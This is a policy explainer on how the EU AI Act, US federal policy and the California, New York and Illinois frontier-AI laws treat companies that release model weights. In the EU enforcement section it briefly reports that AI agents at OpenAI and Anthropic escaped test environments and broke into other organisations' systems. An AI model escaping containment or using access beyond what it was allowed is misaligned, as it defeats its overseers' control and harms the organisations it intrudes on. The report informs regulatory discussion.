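Other fears are mistaken. Nagle has met organisations that believe an open model will make their private data public, or that a Chinese model will send data to China even when it runs on their own servers. But a company that uses DeepSeek's online service does send its data to DeepSeek, so buyers need to know who runs a model as well as who made it.

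## How does the EU's AI Act treat companies that release weights?

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply mainly to the model's provider, usually the developer, even if the developer gave the model away. A European business that downloads a model and runs it unchanged has almost no duties under these rules. The Act exempts developers from some paperwork if they release a model for free under a truly open licence and it is not among the most powerful. Several of the best-known open-weight models do not meet all of these conditions.

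### Who qualifies for the exemption

The Act's exemption frees developers from two documentation duties under Article 53, as the European Commission's *Article 53* page shows, and frees those outside the EU from appointing a representative there under Article 54. Most of the detail comes from guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

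A developer must first determine whether its model is general-purpose. Under the Commission's rough test, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and a model with a billion parameters can reach it. The rules for general-purpose models don't cover a model that does only one job, such as transcribing speech or forecasting the weather, however much compute was used to train it. They therefore probably don't cover Amazon's Chronos forecasting models.

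If the model is general-purpose, the next test is its licence, which must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it bans commercial use or redistribution, or if it requires a separate licence above a certain number of users or for particular commercial uses. The developer may require users to give credit or to share altered versions on the same terms. It may also prohibit uses that would seriously endanger safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the limits are proportionate and don't single out particular users. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) lists this allowance among the changes from the draft. It is still unclear how many uses a licence can prohibit before it stops being open.

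The weights must be public, along with information about the model's architecture and use. That includes what the model can and can't do, what kinds of input and output it handles, and how to build it into a product. The developer does not have to publish the training data or training code.

The model must also be free, and the Commission takes a broad view of what counts as making money from it. A licence that is free for academics but not for businesses counts, as does compulsory paid support, or offering the model only on the developer's own website with advertisements. Collecting personal data in exchange for access also counts, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. Developers may still sell optional services, including support and a premium version with more features. Most of the ways large companies earn money from free models are therefore allowed. For example,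 Google can give away Gemma and sell Gemini, and IBM can charge for hosting Granite.

The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which can be before training finishes. The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards to make this case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

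| Duty | Exempt open-source model | Other general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
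| Notification, safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The EU's legislators dropped transparency duties for openly licensed models because they thought that publishing a model's weights, architecture and instructions already makes it fairly transparent. The two duties about training content still apply because published weights do not reveal whose books or articles the developer trained on. Publishing weights also does not make a dangerous capability safer, so the authorities want both the full documentation and the safety work for any model powerful enough to pose systemic risk, even if it has an open licence.

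### Three models

Meta almost certainly needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content for Muse Glimmer, its 30-billion-parameter model. The model is free under an Apache 2.0 licence, and Meta's sale of the larger Muse Spark models does not count against it. By the usual estimate of training compute, Meta would have had to train Glimmer on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, more than three times what it used for Llama 3.1. Meta trained Glimmer to imitate a bigger model, and the Commission counts the compute that the bigger model uses to write private training text. But a model the size of Muse Spark Open would use less than 1 per cent of the threshold to write a trillion tokens.

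The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is much smaller than Glimmer, but Meta has more to do for it under the Act. Training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which makes the model general-purpose but leaves it far below the systemic-risk threshold. It does not qualify for the open-source exemption, because the 700-million-user clause in its licence matches one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying restriction. Meta must therefore prepare the same documentation as for a closed model. It has until 2 August 2027 because the Act gives extra time for models that were on the market before August 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 would not qualify for the exemption either, because its licence sets a revenue threshold for companies that sell access.

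Suppose Meta reissued Llama 3.1 405B under Apache 2.0. The licence would now qualify, but training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act would presume systemic risk and every duty in the table would apply. Meta could reasonably contest that presumption, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and a 2024 model is now far behind them.

A model's size alone does not determine whether it qualifies for the open-source exemption. DeepSeek-R1, released under an MIT licence, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek could therefore claim the exemption unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk on other grounds. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese commentary, states that frontier models with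 70 billion or more parameters must meet the systemic-risk duties whether or not they are open, but the Commission's guidelines contain no such rule.

### When does a company that fine-tunes a model become a provider?

Most companies that adapt an open-weight model don't legally become its provider, because their training would have to use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Microsoft, for example, retrained DeepSeek-R1 to make MAI-DS-R1. A third of R1's compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a model of that design on another 5 trillion tokens, and Microsoft almost certainly used far less. It is less clear whether Cursor passed the threshold, because it advertises heavy further training of Kimi K2.5 for its coding model, and training agents through practice can use a lot of compute.

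A company that adapts a model often does not know how much compute the original took. If it can't estimate the figure either, the limit on compute for its changes is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. This limit can be much stricter than the one that applies when the figure is known. Because Meta published the details of Llama 3.1 405B, others can use roughly four times as much compute to change it as they could if the figure were unknown.

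A company that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and new data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Act presumes the modified version does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

A business can also become a model's provider without having trained it. If a developer clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU and another company builds the model into a product sold there, that company is the provider. Meta doesn't license its multimodal Llama models to Europeans, but this ban is probably not clear enough to have that effect, because Meta lets Europeans use products that others have built on the models.

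The one-third rule measures compute, so it misses changes that take little compute but make a model more dangerous, such as removing its safety training. The guidelines could in principle still cover such changes, because they treat the compute figure only as an indication of whether a change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers "specifically" when they exceed one third, so a company that stays below it has good reason to think it won't be treated as a provider.

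The Commission justifies the rule partly by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change a model's risk. By the same reasoning, the developer should foresee the effects of small ones. A company that releases the weights of a model with systemic risk would then have to test it with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss.

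### How open source got its exemption

The Commission's first draft of the Act, published in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted to add some. Its text exempted open-source AI components from much of the Act, but the exemption did not cover open-source "foundation models", the term then used for large general-purpose models.

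Open-source groups asked for more in July 2023, when Hugging Face, Creative Commons, the research group EleutherAI and Microsoft-owned GitHub published a joint paper with two other organisations. They argued that rules designed for companies selling finished products would heavily burden researchers and volunteers, and that sharing a component in a public repository should not by itself create legal duties. They wanted the requirements for large models to be proportionate, but did not ask lawmakers to exempt those models.

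France, Germany and Italy pushed harder. In November 2023 they opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied against strict rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, helped the company lobby. Mistral was then known for publishing its weights, so its supporters could present lighter rules as a defence of both open source and European independence.

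In December 2023, the negotiators reached a deal that gave open-source developers their exemption, except for models with systemic risk. The following February, before Parliament's final vote, Mistral launched its best model, Mistral Large, with closed weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. This angered some of the members who had negotiated the law. A company may have good reasons to change its strategy, but the episode shows why an exemption is safer when it applies to each release, as the Act's does, than when it applies to a company with a reputation for openness.

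### Open-washing

Critics had already worried that the exemption would reward "open-washing", which means claiming credit for openness while withholding much of what matters. In 2024, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University compared more than 40 generative AI systems on 14 aspects of openness, such as data, code, documentation and licence. Many developers who called their systems open source released little beyond the weights. The researchers warned that the Act gave companies a new reason to claim the label, because an exempt developer could disclose less to regulators than a closed one.

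The Commission's guidelines, published a year later, address half of this problem. Under the guidelines, neither the Llama licence nor research-only licences qualify as open source, though Meta called Llama open source for years.

Under the AI Act, a developer without the open-source exemption must tell the authorities how it trained its model and how much computing and energy it used. It must also tell firms that build on the model where the training data came from and how it selected the data. An exempt developer can omit all this and publish only the summary of training content. A European company that puts an Apache-licensed model into a product may therefore know less about the model's origins than if it had bought access to a closed one.

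Defenders of the exemption can answer that it waives only a modest amount of paperwork and that the duties that matter most to authors and publishers still apply. They are also right that a much stricter test would exempt almost nobody, as Mozilla's survey of open releases suggests. Without the exemption, the paperwork would burden university groups and small start-ups, which may have nobody to write it.

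This last argument doesn't work for Google or Meta, which have large legal departments and get the same relief for Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer. The exemption looks too generous to them, though the harm is limited because it excludes models with systemic risk. These companies probably benefit more from marketing a model as "open source" than from the reduced paperwork.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice with more specific measures. The Code was published on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

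The safety chapter makes some allowance for open weights. A signatory must protect its most powerful models from theft, but only until it publishes their weights. It also need not protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. A strong open release can therefore reduce the duties of companies with closed models.

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not listed, so most of the biggest publishers of open weights had not signed. Openness alone can't explain their absence, since Google, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral signed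 and also publish weights.

Meta had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was on the wrong path, that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, and that parts of it went far beyond the Act. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European companies had asked the EU to delay the law. The complaint about overreach has some basis. For example, the Act lets developers test for systemic risk themselves, while the Code generally expects them to bring in outside evaluators as well. But signing was voluntary, and a company that disliked the Code's methods could propose its own.

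Meta's refusal to sign the Code changes how it must prove that it complies with the Act, but not its duties under it. The Commission mostly checks whether signatories are following the Code. A company that refuses to sign must report its own measures and explain why they are good enough, which the Commission suggests doing by comparing them with the Code. Meta can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, and it can't cite the Code to get a fine reduced. Signing does not give a company immunity, because only compliance with formal European standards, once they exist, will create a legal presumption that a provider meets its duties.

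In 2026, Meta did sign a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, Huxiu reports, but the Chinese model developers did not.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, that would be around $6 billion.

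An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not affect existing copies. However, open-weight models are easier to evaluate than closed ones. A 2026 implementing regulation (EUR-Lex) sets out how providers must give the Commission and its experts access for testing, but the experts can download an open-weight model themselves. Staffing may limit evaluation more than access does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

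Just before these powers took effect, the EU amended the Act through a package known as the AI Omnibus. The package delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. It did not change the text of the open-source exemption in Article 53. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a new ban, in force since 2 December, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies even to tools published under a free licence, because the Act's prohibitions cover open-source systems.

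The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the requests covered copyright, security and safety, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients. The recipients may well include developers of open models, because the copyright duties apply to all providers.

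*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen said in October the requests also asked how providers monitor the use of their models. A company that sells access can answer from its own records, but one that has published the weights can describe little beyond the use of the copies it hosts. The Commission has not yet said what it would accept from such a company.

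No known EU action so far concerns the release of open weights. The first cases that could lead to penalties involve AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. By early December the Commission was preparing investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, though officially it was still studying the replies.

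The dispute in these two cases could still matter a great deal for open models. The Act does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the summer's tests. The Commission takes the wider view that a provider's safety duties begin when the main training run starts. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could enforce those duties only once a model is on the market. Enforcement at that point would be late but still useful for a closed model, but anyone could already download a copy of an open-weight model.

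## Why did US federal policy turn from licensing proposals to support for open weights between 2023 and 2025?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft asked Congress for a stricter rule that would require developers of the most capable models to hold a licence. Congress never created one, and within a year both companies had mostly stopped asking. The Biden administration then studied open weights and decided that it had too little evidence to restrict them. By July 2025, when the Trump administration endorsed open models, strong Chinese releases had made open weights a matter of national competition.

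### The split of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold. He suggested a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. Senators from both parties, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, liked the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

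Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published a policy blueprint, *Governing AI*. Microsoft wrote of Altman's proposal that "we endorse that call and support the establishment of a new regulator". Under its plan, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous abilities, and have outside experts test the model before release. Data centres that ran such models would also need licences.

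Microsoft's plan would in practice have kept the most capable models closed, although it did not propose a ban on open weights. Microsoft said the licences should cover only a small number of very advanced models. Those models would run only in licensed data centres and be monitored after release, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot guarantee either condition. The plan would also have suited Microsoft, which already ran the data centres for OpenAI's models, but developers could have built their own data centres and had them licensed.

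IBM opposed licensing from the start. Its chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, testified at the same hearing as Altman and asked Congress to make rules for specific uses of AI rather than "regulating the technology itself" (Montgomery, 2023). She said that people use wrenches to build both desks and aeroplanes, and that the law regulates the desks and aeroplanes, not the wrenches. She still wanted fairly demanding rules, including impact assessments for high-risk uses and disclosure of the data used to train a model. In an opinion article for The Hill, she added that a new AI agency would know nothing about railways, while the existing railway regulator does.

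IBM later turned this into a slogan, "supporting open AI innovation, not an AI licensing regime" (Daily Tribune, 2025). In a fuller statement printed by IT-Online, IBM warned that licensing risked "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to keep others out. The worry was fair, since two market leaders had proposed the scheme. IBM also had an interest in regulating uses instead, because such rules put much of the burden on whoever deploys a model rather than whoever builds it.

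Meta made a broader case for openness. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023 that "it is better if AI is developed openly", and praised the voluntary safety commitments that Meta and others had made to the White House (LeCun 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). He didn't propose regulating uses instead of models, but Meta explicitly argued for this in March 2024, when it wrote that policy should "focus on uses".

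A week before LeCun appeared, Microsoft's president had backed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included licensing under an independent body (Smith, 2023, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*). The framework was probably the closest licensing came to becoming federal law, but Congress did not pass it.

### A study instead of a licence

President Biden could not create a licensing agency without Congress. In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, he used existing powers to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. He also asked for a study of open weights, giving the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on large "dual-use" models (those that could seriously threaten security) whose weights were widely available. The study was to cover the risks of people fine-tuning these models or removing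 their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and safety research, and the voluntary or legal measures that might help.

IBM's chief executive, Krishna, welcomed the order in *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, but he was already arguing that open innovation was the best way to deal with safety concerns.

The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president on communications policy. It published its questions in February 2024 in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*. By the end of March it had received 362 comments, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, which summarises many of them.

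### What the companies told NTIA

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft asked NTIA for the general licensing regime they had wanted ten months earlier. OpenAI (2024) proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more assess them for catastrophic risks and reduce any serious ones before release, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. It said the tests for an open release should include fine-tuning the model for harm. OpenAI gave one good example of what a developer loses by publishing weights. It and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using OpenAI's models and cut them off, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the weights themselves. OpenAI nevertheless supported the government's voluntary approach.

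Microsoft (2024) also recommended voluntary frameworks and releasing models in stages, so that developers could spot problems before everyone had a copy. But it kept a narrower version of its old position. If a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Microsoft thought the government might still require a licence or restrict exports.

No public document explains why the two companies changed their emphasis. Part of the reason may be that NTIA had asked about open weights rather than licensing. Microsoft's business had also changed, since by then it was publishing its own Phi models and hosting Llama on Azure.

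Meta (2024) supported common tests and standards but opposed "hard law at this time". It argued that training compute was a poor measure of risk, and compared limits on open models to US export controls on encryption, which the government had largely abandoned. It also argued that if Washington restricted American open models, other countries would supply their own, which might not reflect American values. Meta accepted that some models should stay closed, and had withheld Audiobox, a speech generator, partly because people could use it to impersonate others.

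In the Open Source Initiative's summaries, Google appears more cautious than Meta. It asked for a "rigorous and holistic assessment" of benefits and risks, though it also praised open models for helping small organisations compete. IBM asked the government to preserve the benefits of open innovation. Databricks, then about to release DBRX, went furthest, arguing for allowing open weights even for frontier models. The venture-capital firm a16z warned NTIA that AI companies calling for stricter treatment of open models might be trying to protect themselves from competition.

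Some of the opposition came from outside the industry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, agreed in its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that current models were probably not capable enough to cause one. But it argued that nobody could reliably predict a model's abilities before training, rule out unexpected ones afterwards, or undo a release. This is a serious objection to waiting for evidence, because the evidence might arrive after the weights were public.

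### Why NTIA chose to monitor

In its report of 30 July 2024, NTIA considered restricting open weights, promoting them without conditions, and monitoring them while preparing to act. It chose monitoring, mostly because it found too little research to settle whether publishing weights added danger beyond that of closed models and other existing tools (the marginal risk). Officials would have needed to show this added danger to justify restrictions, which would certainly have hindered researchers and smaller companies.

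NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, judge it against agreed warning signs, and restrict weights later "if warranted", as Axios (2024) reported. It also wanted officials to track how far open models lagged behind closed ones. This partly answers the objection about timing, because if a dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model, the government has some months to respond before anyone can download a model that has it. The answer fails if an open model develops the ability first, or if nobody is monitoring for it.

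Axios counted Meta and IBM as winners, and Google and OpenAI as losers. Calling Google and OpenAI losers is hard to reconcile with the comments to NTIA, since neither company had asked the agency to restrict open weights, though they may have lost a commercial advantage.

### Export controls on closed weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued an export-control rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it limited how many advanced chips different countries could buy, but it also placed export controls on model weights for the first time. A company would generally have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and 18 close allies.

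The Commerce Department exempted published weights from the rule, judging that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being. No known open model was close to the threshold anyway. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each strong open release would have freed some closed models from control.

As a result, a developer might have needed a licence to copy a model to one server in India but not to publish the same weights worldwide. The distinction made sense only while open models stayed well behind the frontier.

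Microsoft had asked for something similar in its comment to NTIA, urging the government to match its definition of an open model to the one in export law, which does not control technology that is already "published". It worried that a model whose licence banned certain uses might not count as published. The rule relied on the existing definition, which gave Microsoft the general result it wanted. But the exemption for published technology was decades old, so officials could have reached that result without Microsoft's letter.

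The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Officials objected to the burden on American companies and to the treatment of dozens of friendly countries as second-tier customers. Nvidia, which stood to lose chip sales, had called the rule "misguided". The withdrawal was therefore mainly about chips and diplomacy. It also removed a control on closed weights, but did not change the rules for open ones.

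### DeepSeek and the Action Plan

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, and Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Politicians drew opposite conclusions. Senator Hawley, who had proposed licensing in 2023, introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. Supporters of open models argued that the United States needed better ones of its own. Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. By May he was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", a request that Fortune (2025) contrasted with his 2023 call for a licensing agency.

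Meta had warned that other countries would take the lead if Washington restricted open weights. DeepSeek made that warning seem prophetic but did not confirm it, because the Chinese company took the lead even though Washington had imposed no restrictions.

The political change had also begun before R1. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, and that month JD Vance, then a senator, warned that large AI companies were using safety fears to win rules that favoured them. So DeepSeek probably made an existing policy more urgent rather than creating it.

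The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, said that open models let start-ups avoid dependence on a single supplier and let businesses keep sensitive data to themselves. It also said that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and that whether to release a model was "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan offered modest practical help. It proposed better access to computing for researchers and start-ups, and gave NTIA the task of encouraging small businesses to adopt open models. It also called for government evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, an idea that returned in a stronger form in 2026.

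### Requests and results

| Company | What it asked for | What happened by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2023 | Licences for highly capable models | Congress passed no licensing law |
| IBM, 2023 | Rules for risky uses, and no licences | No licences, but no general federal law on uses either |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Risk assessments under a voluntary approach | OpenAI signed a voluntary testing agreement with the government in August 2024 |
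| Meta, 2024 | Common standards and no legal limits on open weights | NTIA recommended no immediate limits, and the Action Plan endorsed open models |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Open models to stay outside export controls | The diffusion rule exempted published weights, then the government withdrew it |

Two of the most influential AI companies publicly asked for licensing, with support from senators of both parties, and didn't get it. This is evidence against the idea that large technology companies simply got what they wanted. Licensing would have needed an act of Congress, while leaving open weights alone required no action.

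The companies had a chance to influence NTIA, whose report cites the comments it received. But researchers at Stanford and Princeton also told the agency to base policy on marginal risk, so the companies' arguments may have added little to what academics were already saying.

Some evidence suggests that Meta and a16z influenced the Action Plan. Meta had told NTIA that developers should decide how open each part of a model would be, and that open models would set the standard on which others build. Both ideas appear in the plan in similar words. a16z, which had strong views on open models, had a familiar contact in government because its former partner Sriram Krishnan was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. But many other groups had made the same case by then, and the White House received more than 10,000 comments while preparing the plan. Early drafts would show whose wording reached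 the final text, but the White House has not published them.

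## What do US state laws require of a company that releases weights?

California, New York and Illinois all let a company publish a model's weights without asking permission. If the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, its developer must publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety plan and follow it. None of the three laws has separate rules for open weights. In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have made developers responsible for some of what other people did with their models.

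### SB 1047 and other people's copies

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, at market prices. An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed would need about 56 million hours for 10^26 operations. That would cost $112 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour, so the bill would have applied, but at $1 an hour it would cost $56 million, which is below the threshold.

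Before training a model above both thresholds, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, strong security and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer would have been barred from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm.

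The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off a Llama model on someone else's server. But the duty to take reasonable care before release was not limited to those copies. A company selling access to a closed model could have cited its filters and its power to ban users, while a company publishing the same model's weights would have had to consider what could happen once someone removed the safeguards. Although the bill did not ban open weights, a model could have been safe enough to offer as a service but not to release for download, as under Meta's later framework.

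A developer that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become responsible for the new version. The original developer was meant to stay responsible for smaller changes. But read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards. This was probably a drafting error, because the bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modifications.

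The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty would have been up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones, plus damages. A developer could not have used its licence to pass this liability on to users, which mattered for open weights because permissive licences disclaim liability.

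Cloud companies also had duties when a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model. They had to check the customer's identity, ask what the computing was for and be able to shut the machines down. These duties would have applied to Amazon, Microsoft and Google even if they never trained such a model themselves.

### What the companies said, and what changed

In June 2024 Meta policy executive Rob Sherman wrote to Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required developers to meet standards that did not exist (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Microsoft and Google also sent lawmakers long letters, according to The Markup (2024), and the industry's main public complaint was that the bill endangered open source and start-ups.

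IBM and Amazon were less prominent in the debate, but the AI Alliance, which IBM had founded with Meta, opposed the bill. A coalition of trade groups also opposed it, in a May 2024 letter published by the software industry association SIIA (2024). The coalition objected that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before they started training, and said the federal government was already dealing with the issue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce later wrote to the governor and cited two Californian Democrats in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had criticised the bill.

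Wiener amended the bill to address several of these objections. He limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and added the fine-tuning threshold, both of which helped companies that publish weights. A "reasonable care" standard replaced the safety determination. The bill's April text would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers, but the final bill had a nine-member board instead, with one seat for the open-source community.

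After the last large amendments in August, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI (2024) still opposed it and asked for federal regulation. A year earlier, OpenAI and Microsoft had asked Congress to require licences, so they were now opposing a state bill lighter than the federal scheme they had proposed. A company can consistently oppose a state bill because it wants one national rule, but Congress was not about to pass one.

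Meta's complaint was strongest against a duty to shut down copies it did not hold, which Wiener removed. The remaining duty was demanding but not impossible to meet. A developer can fine-tune its own model for harm before release to see how dangerous it becomes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss a year later, but it cannot test against methods that nobody has invented yet. A court would have had to decide how much foresight "reasonable care" required, and Meta had good reason to dislike that uncertainty.

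Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. His objection was to the thresholds and applied equally to open and closed models.

### Three similar laws

Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their work, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations that he had criticised a year before, but its duties are much lighter, so a mistake about which models to cover matters less.

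New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it. The version the legislature had passed prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, removes that prohibition. It closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act also has lower fines than the original proposal and does not require outside audits.

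Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires audits, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law left them out.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
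|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

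All three states define frontier models and large developers in nearly the same way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a short report when it releases one, giving the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its risk tests and their results. It must also publish its safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules, although smaller developers, such as start-ups, must also publish the release report.

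The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed one chamber, has the auditor check whether the developer followed the law and its own plan, but does not require the auditor to decide whether the model is safe. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because the developers they cover will operate in those states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that modest state bills resembling existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding bills failed. This suits large companies, most of which had already published safety plans.

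### What changes when the weights are public

Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the laws define deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". An open release therefore needs the same report as a closed one. But developers have to describe how they protect weights only for weights they haven't released.

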